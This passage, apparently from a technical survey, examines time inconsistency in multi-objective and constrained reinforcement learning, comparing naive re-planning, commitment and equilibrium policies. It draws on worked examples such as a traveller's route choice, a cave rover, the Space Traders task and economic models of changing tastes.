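By this test, a standard example of time inconsistency does not qualify. In *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) describe a process with three states and two returns, which they combine using a generalised Gini function with weights of 5/9 and 4/9. From the first state, the best plan is to go up twice, but an agent that starts in the second state prefers to go down. They identify this as what decision theorists call dynamic inconsistency. But neither the process nor the plan involves chance, so no other branch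 affects the average. An agent in the second state that adds the reward from its first step, and discounts later rewards from the original start, faces the original comparison again and goes up.

### White's example

In the luck example, the past matters because it shows how lucky the agent has been. In 1982, White published a theorem showing that a non-stationary policy can be better even when nothing happens by chance, if the agent may not randomise. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. As Roijers and colleagues state the theorem, a non-stationary policy can Pareto-dominate a deterministic stationary policy that no other deterministic stationary policy dominates. A ban on randomising can make sense in medicine, where choosing a patient's treatment by coin toss may be unethical.

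White's example is the one-state process met earlier, with actions that give (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). A deterministic stationary policy must repeat one action forever. Repeating the third returns

$$\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big) = \Big(\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma^2},\ \frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\Big).$$

Alternating between the first two, starting with the first, collects 3 of the first reward at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and 3 of the second at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. It returns

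$$\Big(\frac{3}{1-\gamma^2},\ \frac{3\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\Big).$$

Strict alternation always gives a larger first return than repeating the third action, because $3 > 1+\gamma$. It also gives a larger second return when $3\gamma > 1+\gamma$, or $\gamma > 0.5$. This threshold applies only to strict alternation. Taking the first action once and then the second forever returns $(3,\ 3\gamma/(1-\gamma))$. When $\gamma$ is between 1/3 and 2/3, this is better on both rewards than repeating the third action.

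If the agent can randomise, the effect on its goal depends on whether it applies the utility to average returns or to the returns from each run. The table uses the smaller of the two returns as the utility, with $\gamma = 0.9$. No policy can score above 15, because the two returns never add up to more than 30.

| Policy | Utility of expected returns | Expected utility of returns |
|---|---|---|
| Always (1, 1) | 10 | 10 |
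| Alternate between (3, 0) and (0, 3) | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Toss a fair coin between them at every step | 15 | about 12.2 |
| Toss once, then repeat the same action forever | 15 | 0 |
| (3, 0) in steps 1 to 6 and step 12, (0, 3) in all others | 14.998 | 14.998 |

Roijers and colleagues point out that a mixture like the single toss can replace the non-stationary policy. This is correct if the agent applies its utility function to average returns, but if it applies the function to the return of each run, the single toss is the worst policy in the table. The fixed schedule in the last row does almost as well as any policy can under both criteria, and the agent only needs to know the time to follow it.

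Vamplew and Foale say that an agent may not need the accrued return in its state if that return is the same every time it reaches a given state, and they give fully deterministic environments as an example. White's process is fully deterministic but doesn't meet this condition, because the agent returns to its only state at every step with a different accrued return.

### Are policies that use the past fairer?

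In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies*, Siddique and colleagues apply the generalised Gini function to expected returns and claim that for any such process, some non-stationary policy has a higher welfare score than every stationary policy. But in their formula the score is only at least as high. This weaker claim is true but not very informative, because a policy that can use the past can also ignore it. The stronger claim cannot hold for every process, since all policies are the same in a process with one action.

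It also cannot hold against stationary policies that may randomise, as long as all rewards share one discount factor. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer had already proved in 2020 that some stationary randomised policy is optimal for this goal, and for any other monotonic function of expected returns. Such a policy can match the occupancy measure of any other policy. Li and Czarnecki (2019), in *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning*, likewise state that stationary randomised policies suffice only when the rewards share a discount factor.

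The 2026 proof wrongly assumes that a stationary policy must choose the action with the best score for the future alone. An agent can also choose a stationary policy for its effect on the whole run. In the example with an accrued return of (10, 0), "choose (0, 10) in this state" is a stationary rule, and it earns the full score of 10 if the agent always arrives with (10, 0). The proof therefore compares planning from the start with re-planning after a reset, and the difference is the score lost by forgetting the accrued return.

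Whether an agent gains from using the past can depend on the criterion, as an example from Roijers and colleagues shows. The agent reaches a state with an accrued return of (5, 0) or (3, 3), then chooses (4, 4) or (0, 5), and its utility is the smaller of its two total returns. Suppose both histories are equally likely. The best policy that uses the past chooses (0, 5) after (5, 0) and (4, 4) after (3, 3), so the runs end with (5, 5) and (7, 7). These average (6, 6), so the expected utility of returns and the utility of expected returns are both 6. An agent that ignores the past and always chooses (4, 4) scores 5.5 under both criteria. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin instead, its expected returns are also (6, 6), so the utility of expected returns is again 6, but its expected utility of returns is only 4.75.

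| Stationary policies in the comparison | Utility of expected returns | Expected utility of returns |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic only | Using the past can be strictly better | Using the past can be strictly better |
| Randomised as well | Never strictly better, with a common discount factor | Using the past can be strictly better |

The experiments in the 2026 paper do not test the claim in the cases where it fails. Siddique and colleagues compare three of their own algorithms. The first learns deterministic policies that ignore the accrued return, the second deterministic policies that use it, and the third randomised policies that use it. In a test with two endangered species, welfare scores rose in that order. This fits White's result, but the comparison lacks an algorithm that learns stationary randomised policies, which are sufficient according to the 2020 theorem. In another test,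 the agent gathers gold, gems and stones, and the state already includes how many of each it has collected, so even the supposedly stationary policies could use the past.

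## What re-planning costs

In most of the examples so far, re-planning makes an agent worse off only on average, by the standard it used at the start. In Haviv's example, the agent breaks its original limit but earns more in every run that reaches the decision. Re-planning can be defended there because the average included a branch the agent can no longer reach. Osogami and Morimura describe a case where this defense fails, because re-planning makes the agent worse off whatever happens.

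### The traveller

A traveller drives from A to C through either B or B′, each 10 minutes from A. Traffic is normal with probability 0.8 and busy otherwise, and she learns which when she reaches B or B′. One road leads from B to C. From B′ she can drive directly to C, or cross to B in 5 minutes and continue from there.

| Rest of the journey | Minutes in normal traffic | Minutes in busy traffic |
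|---|---|---|
| From B | 50 | 110 |
| From B′, directly | 60 | 70 with probability 0.8, otherwise 150 |
| From B′, through B | 55 | 115 |

She wants the shortest expected journey whose variance is at most 360. Without randomisation she has five plans:

| Plan | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 72 | 576 |
| A-B′-C | 75.2 | 312.96 |
| A-B′-B-C | 77 | 576 |
| A-B′, then through B if normal, directly if busy | 71.2 | 358.56 |
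| A-B′, then directly if normal, through B if busy | 81 | 484 |

The fourth plan has the lowest mean of all five, so she would choose it even without the limit on variance.

At B′ she solves the problem again. If traffic is normal, both travel times are certain, and she goes through B as planned. If traffic is busy, the direct road takes 86 minutes on average, but its variance of 1,024 exceeds the limit. (Osogami and Morimura print 1,124, which would also exceed it.) Going through B takes 115 minutes for certain, so she does that instead.

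She therefore always drives A-B′-B-C, which takes 65 minutes in normal traffic and 125 in busy traffic. A-B-C would have taken 60 or 120, so she arrives five minutes later than necessary in either case. The only reason to prefer B′ to B was that she could take the direct road in busy traffic, but she refuses to take it then.

A sure loss is a stronger objection to re-planning than a loss on average. An average loss depends on the probabilities and on which branches still count, and an agent that has already moved down one branch can dispute both. The traveller's five-minute loss depends on neither, because she prefers to arrive earlier whether she judges from A, B′ or C, and no news about the traffic could justify her route. Osogami and Morimura therefore conclude that the returns from re-planning can be "surely dominated".

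One weakness of the comparison is that A-B-C also exceeds the variance limit, so a traveller who respects the limit at A could not have chosen it. But the route she ends up taking has the same variance, 576, so she can't use the limit to justify it. If she foresees at A what she will do at B′, she finds that no route meets the limit.

The loss is also certain only because she is not allowed to randomise. If she could flip a weighted coin at B′, she could take the direct road on about 21 percent of busy days and stay within the limit. On some of those days she would arrive earlier than by A-B-C, but her average journey would still be longer, at 75.8 minutes instead of 72.

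Osogami and Morimura's second version does not have this gap. The traveller has no limit and minimises the average of the worst 20 percent of journey times. From A, the second and fourth plans tie at 96 minutes, and both go through B′. At B′ in busy traffic, the worst 20 percent of journeys take 150 minutes by the direct road and 115 minutes through B, so she again ends up driving A-B′-B-C. Letting her toss a coin to pick the road would not change her choice, because any chance of taking the direct road adds 150-minute journeys to the worst 20 percent.

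### The rover

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, which Ho, Becker and colleagues published in 2024, describes a similar loss for a rover exploring a cave. Driving over rocks damages its wheels, at a cost of 10, and its expected cost may be at most 5. Tunnel A offers the higher reward but is rocky with probability 0.5. Before the rover chooses a tunnel, it receives an observation that is correct 80 percent of the time. If the observation indicates rocks, the expected cost of entering A rises to 8, and otherwise it falls to 2. The two observations are equally likely, so the expected cost of entering A regardless is

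$$0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5.$$

This meets the limit, and the best plan is to enter A even when it is probably rocky.

Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". In some runs, determined by chance, the agent knowingly exceeds the limit to gain reward, even though it could stay within it. They attribute this to the form of the problem, not to the algorithms that solve it. Banning randomisation would not help, since the plan to enter A involves no randomisation. The name fits a single rover with one set of wheels better than a fleet with a shared repair budget.

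A rover that re-plans after seeing signs of rocks stays out of A, because 8 is more than 5. This protects the wheels but can leave the rover worse off than if it had never approached the tunnels. In a simplified version of the problem, the rover can avoid the tunnels by taking a detour that earns 10 at a cost of 5. Entering A whatever it observes earns 12, so the rover plans to do that and skips the detour. If it then re-plans and enters A only when A looks clear, it earns the 12 in about half of all runs, or roughly 6 on average. A rover that foresaw its own re-planning would have taken the detour and earned 10.

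Much of the loss therefore comes from making the first plan as if there would be no re-planning. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) objects that an existing planning method gives suboptimal results because each planning session does not account for later sessions enforcing the constraint again.

### The benchmarks

Ho and colleagues measured the effect in six tasks. One is the simplified rover problem. In another, the agent incurs a cost to listen before it opens one of two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Three are versions of RockSample, in which a rover collects samples from rocks, and the last is a larger cave with three tunnels. They ran two versions of a planner called CGCP. One planned once and kept its plan, while the other re-planned before every action, with up to 300 seconds each time. The re-planning version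 subtracted the expected cost of its earlier steps from its cost limit, so a failure to account for those steps does not explain its losses. A run counts as a violation if the expected cost of the steps taken exceeds the limit.

| Task | Reward, plan kept | Reward, re-planned | Violations, plan kept | Violations, re-planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified rover | 12.00 | 6.12 | 51% | 0% |
| Tiger | −1.69 | −2.98 | 75% | 14% |
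| RockSample (4,4) | 10.43 | 1.68 | 51% | 78% |
| RockSample (5,7) | 11.98 | 9.64 | 41% | 18% |
| RockSample (7,8) | 10.78 | 11.17 | 36% | 20% |
| Tunnels | 1.61 | 1.22 | 50% | 31% |

Re-planning lowered the reward in five of the six tasks. The gain in the sixth is well within sampling error. Ho and colleagues simulated only 100 re-planned runs per task, compared with 1,000 for the fixed plans, and the re-planned average for that task has a standard error of 1.53. The loss in the tiger task is also within sampling error, but the other four losses are clear.

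Ho and colleagues write that re-planning reduced the violation rate but not to zero. In their figures, however, the rate did reach zero in the simplified rover problem, and in RockSample (4,4) it rose from 51 to 78 percent while most of the reward was lost. Violations can remain because each new plan still limits only an average over possible outcomes. The plan can again offset a branch that exceeds the limit with one that stays well below it, and if the agent then ends up in the first branch, it may have no way to get back under the limit.

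These are small tasks, and Ho and colleagues ran only one planner both ways, so the size of the losses may differ on other problems. Their remedy is to add limits at every later point. In November 2026, Gan and Mandal returned to the problem with similar limits for agents that observe the state directly. One of their examples is an online service that may enter a congested state. Its expected failures from then on should be acceptable, not just the average from the start.

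### Learners that re-plan at every step

Some learning algorithms re-plan constantly without being explicitly programmed to. Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, estimates the return from each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. When there are several rewards, each estimate is a vector, and the learner picks the action whose vector scores highest under the scalarisation. It therefore solves the problem again in every state it enters.

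Re-planning does no harm when the agent maximizes a single summed reward, by Bellman's principle. With a nonlinear function of expected returns, the best action also depends on branches the agent did not enter, which the vectors in its current state do not describe. Mertens and colleagues call the utility of expected returns perhaps the most common criterion in the field, so the problem could affect many systems.

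Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley's *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) appears to have been the first paper to point this out for learning algorithms. Others may have missed it because most of the field's benchmark tasks were deterministic. In the paper's two-step example, Space Traders, a ship carries goods from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment, choosing one of three routes each way.

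| Route | Outward: chance of success | Outward: mean time | Return: chance of success | Return: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 1 | 12 | 1 | 10 |
| Direct | 0.9 | 5.5 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |

The goal is to minimise the mean time while completing at least 88 percent of missions. The best plan that does not randomise is to go out directly and return indirectly. It succeeds with probability 0.9 and takes $5.5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 14.5$ on average.

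A Q-learner does not find this plan. At B it chooses the direct route back, because that route succeeds 90 percent of the time and is faster than the indirect one. The accrued return does not help, because the reward for success comes only at the end, so every ship at B has received none. The learner has no information about the one ship in ten that never reached B.

If the return is direct, going out directly would succeed with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ and teleporting with probability 0.765, so the learner goes out indirectly. Its policy also succeeds with probability 0.9, but every journey lasts 19 or 20, with an average of 19.9, whereas no journey under the best plan lasts more than 16.

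Unlike the traveller, this learner uses estimates at A that already reflect what it will do at B. An agent that set out with the best plan and re-planned at B would take the direct route both ways and succeed only 81 percent of the time. The learner stays within the limit, but its journey is longer.

Vamplew and colleagues trace the problem to a 2007 report on planning by Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati. In the report's example, an agent wants to succeed at least 60 percent of the time at the lowest expected cost. After a first step that costs 1, it enters one of two branches:

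| Branch | Probability | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | Pay 50, succeed for certain | Pay 10, succeed half the time |
| 2 | 0.8 | Pay 30, succeed 75% of the time | Pay nothing, always fail |

The best plan pays 10 in the first branch and 30 in the second, for a success rate of 70 percent and an expected cost of 27. If the agent applies the 60 percent requirement in each branch separately, it pays 50 in the first. This raises the expected cost by 8, to 35, and the success rate to 80 percent, which is more reliability than the agent needed.

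Choosing actions by local vectors can also fail in a deterministic environment, as Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) show in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, the utility is twice the first return minus the product of the other two. The first action leads to a state with two equally good options, $(7,-1,-5)$ and $(7,-5,-1)$, each worth 9. The second leads to a state where the best option is $(8,-3,-3)$, worth 7. A learner that breaks ties at random records the average of the first two options, $(7,-3,-3)$, which is worth only 5, so it chooses the second action and gets 7 instead of 9. The error comes from averaging over the learner's own random choices, and the goal itself is not time-inconsistent. Breaking ties in a fixed way reduces the problem but does not remove it.

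### Attempts at a remedy

Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, tried three remedies on Space Traders. They trained each learner 20 times, for 20,000 journeys each, and counted how often it ended with the best plan. The estimates settle if the learning rate falls to zero, but a constant rate keeps them shifting with the random outcomes of recent journeys.

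| Method | Best plan found, constant rate | Best plan found, falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multi-objective Q-learning | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Penalty for every lost ship | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Statistics on journeys that miss the current state | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Whole plan chosen at the start | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With steadier estimates the ordinary learner ended with the indirect-then-direct policy all 20 times, so its one success was an accident of noise.

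The first remedy changes the reward, so that a lost ship counts as −1 on the success measure. This learner records expected past rewards instead of actual ones. After a direct outward journey, its record at B is −0.1, an average over the ships that arrived and those that did not. Because the average includes the lost ships, the learner returns by the indirect route. But the remedy is fragile. When Ding and colleagues added a state that delayed the penalty by one step, the record at B went back to zero, and the learner found the best plan in none of 20 trials.

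The second remedy supplies the missing information more directly. The learner estimates the probability $p$ of visiting its current state and the average return $E$ of the journeys that do not visit it. It then scores each action by applying the scalarisation to

$$p\,(P + Q) + (1-p)\,E,$$

where $P$ is the average return accrued on reaching the state and $Q$ is the estimated return from the action onwards. This is the same correction that restores the original plan in the delivery problem.

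But the learner has to estimate $p$ and $E$ while still trying other actions, so the estimates do not describe the policy it is evaluating. Ding and colleagues exposed this error by swapping the times of the outward and return journeys, which makes indirect-then-direct the best plan. The learner still preferred direct-then-indirect in 15 of 20 trials with a constant rate and in all 20 with a falling one. Its exploratory actions made it underestimate the chance of reaching B, so it rejected the direct return as too risky. In the original task, the same error happened to favour the right plan.

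The third remedy avoids local choices by having the learner pick one of the nine complete plans at the start of each journey and commit to it. With a constant learning rate, the learner still missed the best plan in 6 of 20 trials. Noise alone must be responsible, since the learner makes no choices along the way. The best plan's success rate of 0.9 is so close to the required 0.88 that a few failures can make it look unacceptable. At one point, several lucky journeys made the plan of going directly both ways look best.

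Choosing among complete plans works only in very small problems. With three actions available in each state, two states give nine plans, but twenty states give almost 3.5 billion. Ding and colleagues therefore suggest methods that adjust the parameters of a whole policy, although most of these produce randomised policies, which some applications rule out. For raising the smallest expected return, *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a method that still learns from value estimates but optimises that minimum directly.

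## Commitment, re-planning and agreement with later selves

By studying consumers, economists worked out what an agent can do about a time-inconsistent goal. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time and gives more weight to uses nearer the present. Unless that weight falls at a constant rate with delay, she will later want to change her plan, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

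A person who doesn't foresee her own changes of plan will keep re-planning. One who does can bind herself to her first plan or look for what Strotz calls "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". The terms "naive" and "sophisticated" for these two kinds of people apparently come from a 1968 article by Robert Pollak, according to Tyson's *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* (2007). In 1973 Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari treated the person at each date as a separate player in a game.

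### Three ways to act

These ideas also apply to an agent whose goal never changes, because they depend only on how the agent scores policies in each situation. Let $J_h(\pi)$ be the score the agent gives policy $\pi$ when it sets up its problem again in situation $h$, and let $J_0(\pi)$ be the score it gives $\pi$ at the start.

- A *committed* agent finds a policy that maximises $J_0$ and follows it in every situation.
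- A *naive* agent finds a policy that maximises $J_h$ in each situation $h$, takes the first action of that policy, and then plans again.
- A *sophisticated* agent works out what it will do later and treats those choices as fixed. In each situation $h$ it takes the action that gives the highest $J_h$ when those choices follow.

Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, define the three agents this way for problems such as when to leave a casino. A gambler who misjudges probabilities in a certain way may plan to keep playing while she is winning and to stop if she loses. If she is naive, she may do the reverse, stopping after a gain and continuing after a loss.

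Adding one earlier choice to the delivery problem distinguishes the three agents. The goal is still to maximize the smaller of the two villages' expected deliveries. Half the time, snow blocks the road and the truck brings (0, 10). Otherwise, the driver chooses between (10, 0) and (4, 4). Before the weather is known, the agent can now instead hire a carrier who brings 3 crates to each village in any weather.

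| Agent | First choice | Choice on an open road | Expected deliveries | Score at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | Truck | (10, 0) | (5, 5) | 5 |
| Sophisticated | Carrier | None | (3, 3) | 3 |
| Naive | Truck | (4, 4) | (2, 7) | 2 |

The naive agent sends the truck because it expects a score of 5. The sophisticated agent knows that the driver will choose (4, 4), which makes the truck worth 2, so it hires the carrier.

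The naive agent's last choice is at least the best one by the standard it holds on the open road. Tyson quotes an older complaint that naive behaviour can, in hindsight, make no sense from any point of view. The traveller who always arrives five minutes later than necessary is an example.

### Paying to lose an option

Without the carrier, the agent makes no choice before the weather is known, so foresight alone changes nothing. The sophisticated agent ends up with (4, 4) on the open road, just like the naive one. The plan scores 2 with (4, 4) available and 5 without it, so the agent would give up to 3 units of its score to have that option removed beforehand. If it gave up all 3, the expected deliveries would be (2, 2) instead of (2, 7), and the agent would be indifferent between them. If the carrier is available, the agent can secure a score of 3 even with (4, 4) available, so it would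 give up at most 2.

A limit can make the agent willing to give up even more. In Haviv's example, the agent at x knows that it will choose b at y, which breaks the limit it accepted at x. Because no amount of reward makes up for a broken limit, the agent would give up any amount of its reward to have b removed.

A naive agent would pay nothing in either case, because it expects to keep to its plan. An observer can therefore infer what an agent expects to do from the options it wants removed. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) build a theory on such choices in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*. They infer that someone who strictly prefers a smaller set of options expects to choose one of the excluded options when it is available.

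Strotz thought that people pay for such restrictions all the time. He pointed to savings clubs with poor interest rates, and to his own choice to have a nine-month salary paid over twelve months although he could have used the interest. Tyson is more doubtful about some evidence of this kind, because retirement plans that lock up savings may reflect governments' and employers' wish to influence savers, not savers' wish to bind themselves.

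### Finding an equilibrium policy

The sophisticated agent follows an equilibrium policy, from which no later self wishes to deviate given what all still later selves do. In symbols, $\pi$ is an equilibrium policy if

$$J_h(\pi) \ge J_h(a,\pi) \quad \text{for every situation } h \text{ and every action } a,$$

where $(a,\pi)$ means taking action $a$ now and following $\pi$ afterwards. The condition compares $\pi$ only with policies that change the present action. Choosing (4, 4) on the open road can therefore be part of an equilibrium even though the agent would do better at the start with a different plan for that road.

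In a finite problem the agent can find such a policy by working backwards:

1. In each situation where only one decision remains, choose the action with the best score there.
2. Move one decision back. For each action, work out the expected returns that follow if the later choices stay as they are.
3. Score those expected returns by the goal as posed in that situation, and choose the best action.
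4. Repeat until the start.

Bellman's method also works backwards, but it can average the scores of the later situations. With an inconsistent goal, that average generally differs from the agent's current score for the same future. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (Lesmana and Pun, 2021) therefore adds correction terms to the recursion. Each correction is the difference between how the later selves and the present self value some part of the future.

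The earlier example with a random first reward of 0 or 1 shows the size of such a correction. The agent's score is the mean of its total reward minus 3 times the variance. Suppose it always takes 1 as its second reward. Its later selves already know the first reward, so they face no variance and score the policy at 1 or 2, for an average of 1.5. The first self scores the same policy at 0.75. The correction is the difference of 0.75, which is 3 times the variance of 0.25 that only the first self faces.

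Lesmana and Pun turn the backward procedure into a learning method called backward policy iteration. Ordinary policy iteration replaces actions with better ones, and Bellman's principle ensures that the whole policy improves. This guarantee fails for time-inconsistent goals. Their method revises the last step first and works backward, and a policy counts as better if each revised action improves the score given the later revisions. They prove that the method ends in an equilibrium policy. It needs more memory than ordinary policy iteration because it must store corrections for every date and state from which a self might look ahead. It also covers only problems with a fixed end date and policies that do not randomise. They test it on an investor who weighs the mean of her wealth against its variance.

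A naive agent can also reach an equilibrium by observing its own behavior. In a training scheme of Hu and Zhou's, the agent faces the same problem repeatedly and expects its later selves to do what they did in the previous round. Its last decision is correct even in the first round, because no later decision follows. After one round it therefore predicts that decision correctly and makes the correct decision in the period before, and so on. With $T$ periods it needs at most $T-1$ rounds. One round is enough in the delivery problem with the carrier, because the agent sees that it chose (4, 4) on the open road and hires the carrier next time.

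*Here, there and everywhere* (Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo, 2026) extends dynamic programming in continuous time to goals that use the current state as a reference point, such as those of an investor whose tolerance for risk depends on her present wealth. As her wealth changes, so does the standard by which she judges the rest of the plan. The method therefore keeps a value for each possible reference point, instead of one value per state, and at every moment uses the one whose reference point matches the current state.

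Because the reference point moves with the state, the equation for the equilibrium value has extra terms. Like Lesmana and Pun's corrections, these terms account for the change in standard from one self to the next. Most earlier results for such goals relied on proposing a smooth solution and then checking that it was an equilibrium. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo instead derive the equation from the equilibrium itself, although only for systems whose randomness the agent cannot influence. They treat nonlinear functions of expected values as a separate source of inconsistency, so their result does not directly cover the delivery problem.

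### Inconsistent discounting

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, study agents that weight future rewards differently as they age. They prove that such an agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if its weights at different ages are proportional. For example, a time-consistent agent that gives a reward at step 5 twice the weight of one at step 6 must keep that ratio until step 5. A fixed end date satisfies this condition, but a moving horizon violates it.

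The loss from naive re-planning, by the first self's standard, is at most the sum of the changes in the weights over the relevant period. Small violations, such as rounding errors in a consistent discount rate, therefore do little harm, but large ones can ruin an agent. Suppose an agent can collect a reward once, and the reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. If the agent cares only about the current step and the next one, it prefers at every step to wait one more, so it never collects anything.

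Their smallest example has two decisions. At the first step, the agent can take a reward of 4 and get nothing more, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it chooses at the second step between 3 immediately and 1 followed by 3 at the third step. The first self weights the three steps 2, 1 and 2. The second self weights the second and third steps 3 and 1.

| Agent | Rewards | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
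|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Sophisticated | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Naive | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |

Foresight saves the first self 3 of the 4 units it would lose by naive re-planning. But the second self gets no reward from its own step onwards. Both selves would be better off under commitment.

### Where equilibrium planning fails

This result also appears in problems beyond one small tree. Ni, Si and Zhang (2020), in *Handle Time-Inconsistent Optimal Control via Fictitious Game*, quote a finding by Caliendo and Findley about investing in a project, doing an unpleasant task and eating a cake over time. In these problems, commitment can be better than the equilibrium for every self once the number of selves passes a low threshold. Each self in an equilibrium chooses its best response to what later selves will do, but it cannot offer its own restraint in exchange for theirs.

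Ni and colleagues look for a compromise between the two policies. In their approach, an imaginary committed planner and the real agent choose their actions together, and both face a penalty that grows with the squared difference between those actions. A larger penalty pulls the two policies together more strongly.

An agent may also have several equilibria. In the example with the growing reward, one equilibrium is to collect at odd steps and wait at even ones, and another is the reverse. Under the first, the agent takes 1/2 immediately, because if it waited, it would not collect until the third step, and the first self does not care about rewards at that step. Under the second, it waits once and takes 2/3. The first self prefers the second equilibrium, and Lattimore and Hutter suggest that this self could choose it by moving first. But they know of little work on how the selves would settle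 on one equilibrium in general, and they regard this as a reason to avoid inconsistent discounting.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium exists if the agent has finitely many actions and observations and distant rewards matter little enough. There may be no equilibrium if the range of choices is continuous. Gul and Pesendorfer give a four-period example, based on one by Peleg and Yaari, in which each self gives full weight to its own consumption and half weight to all later consumption.

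In period 1 the agent picks a number $\gamma$ between 0.4 and 0.8 and consumes $1-\gamma$. In period 2 it can consume 0.4, which guarantees it 1 in each of the last two periods, or it can consume 1. If it consumes 1, it can then either consume $\gamma$ in period 3 and nothing afterwards, or wait and consume 1 in period 4. The third self values waiting at 0.5, so it waits if $\gamma$ is below 0.5 and takes $\gamma$ if it is above 0.5. If $\gamma$ is exactly 0.5, the third self is indifferent and does what the second self prefers, which is to wait.

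| Choice of γ | What the later selves do | Consumption in the four periods | Value to the first self |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Consume 1, then wait | 1 − γ, 1, 0, 1 | 2 − γ |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.8 | Consume 0.4 and secure the rest | 1 − γ, 0.4, 1, 1 | 2.2 − γ |

The first self wants $\gamma$ as small as possible but above 0.5. The value it gets approaches 1.7 as $\gamma$ falls towards 0.5, but drops to 1.5 at 0.5 itself. For any $\gamma$ above 0.5, a slightly smaller one is better, so the first self has no best choice. It would have one if it could choose only among finitely many numbers.

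A different tie-breaking rule would fix this example, but Gul and Pesendorfer note that any rule based only on past consumption causes similar problems in other cases. To solve this, Peleg and Yaari let a later self's behaviour depend on which options the agent has faced before.

Strotz did not see these difficulties, because he thought that a sophisticated person behaves like someone with a constant discount rate. In his derivation, each self only spreads a fixed amount over its own brief interval, so no self decides how much to leave for later. Tyson reports that Pollak showed the analysis was defective. Lattimore and Hutter later constructed an example whose equilibrium policy is not optimal under any discount function.

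### What commitment requires

A committed agent needs a record of what it decided, and the simplest is the policy itself, for example "if the road is open, drive to A". This is easy to follow but fits only the circumstances the planner had in mind. Suppose the driver finds that a weak bridge always limits the load for A to 3 crates. Driving to A whenever the road is open would then give expected deliveries of (1.5, 5), while choosing (4, 4) instead would give (2, 7), which is better by the original goal.

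An agent can adapt to the bridge without re-planning naively if it has stored the changed goal, which still counts the deliveries on the blocked road. With a limit of 3 crates, it chooses (4, 4). With a limit of 6, it still drives to A, because then the smaller expected delivery is 3 instead of 2.

Stored prices or weights take up less memory but are valid only near the original plan. If the score is the product of the expected deliveries, the original weights of the two villages are equal. With a limit of 6 crates, the agent would compare 6 with 8 and choose (4, 4). That choice would make the product at the start 14, while driving to A would make it 15.

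The record also has to remain in force when a later self has a reason to drop it. On the open road, the driver would sacrifice up to 4 units to get (4, 4) back, more than the 3 the agent would have sacrificed to remove it. Strotz distinguishes binding oneself irrevocably from arranging a penalty for one's future self. A penalty works here only if the driver loses more than 4 units by choosing (4, 4) and cannot cancel the penalty.

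### When the model may be wrong

Strotz argued that people don't bind themselves more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities. The same person would pay both to remove a temptation and to keep options open.

Lesmana and Pun make a similar case for agents that learn while they act. A random environment may turn out differently from what the agent first expected, and a long horizon makes this worse. They therefore argue that an agent acting for a person should keep its plan open to revision, and they prefer equilibrium policies because these survive re-evaluation. But they acknowledge in a footnote that these policies are robust only to the agent's own inconsistency, not to risks in the outside world. An equilibrium policy computed from a wrong model can be as mistaken as a committed policy.

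The delivery problem shows how much the model matters. Suppose the agent planned for a 50 percent chance of snow, but the true chance is 10 percent. The table gives the smaller expected delivery under the true probability, with no carrier available.

| What the agent does on an open road | Score if the chance of snow is 50% | Score if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the first plan, (10, 0) | 5 | 1 |
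| Re-plan from the open road, (4, 4) | 2 | 3.6 |
| Solve the original problem again with the true probability | 5 | 4.2 |

Naive re-planning does better than the first plan, even by the agent's initial standard, if the true chance of snow is below 2/7 (about 29 percent). Above that, commitment does better. An agent that is unsure of its model has to weigh the model's likely error against the loss from re-planning.

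The approach in the last row avoids much of this conflict. When the agent learns that snow is rare, it returns to the original problem, corrects the probability, and finds that it should choose (10, 0) one time in nine when the road is open. It changes its plan because the model was wrong, but it still counts the blocked road as something that could have happened. The agent must have stored the original problem to do this, since the old policy alone does not contain enough information.

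Such an agent also has to distinguish evidence that justifies a new plan from outcomes the first plan already allowed for. Years of weather records are evidence about the chance of snow and may justify a new plan, but a single open road is only weak evidence about that chance, and the first plan allowed for it. The driver would gain 4 units by dropping the plan and so is not a reliable judge of the difference. It is safer to leave the decision about the model to someone who does not yet know whether the road is open.

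## Changing the goal so that re-planning agrees with the plan

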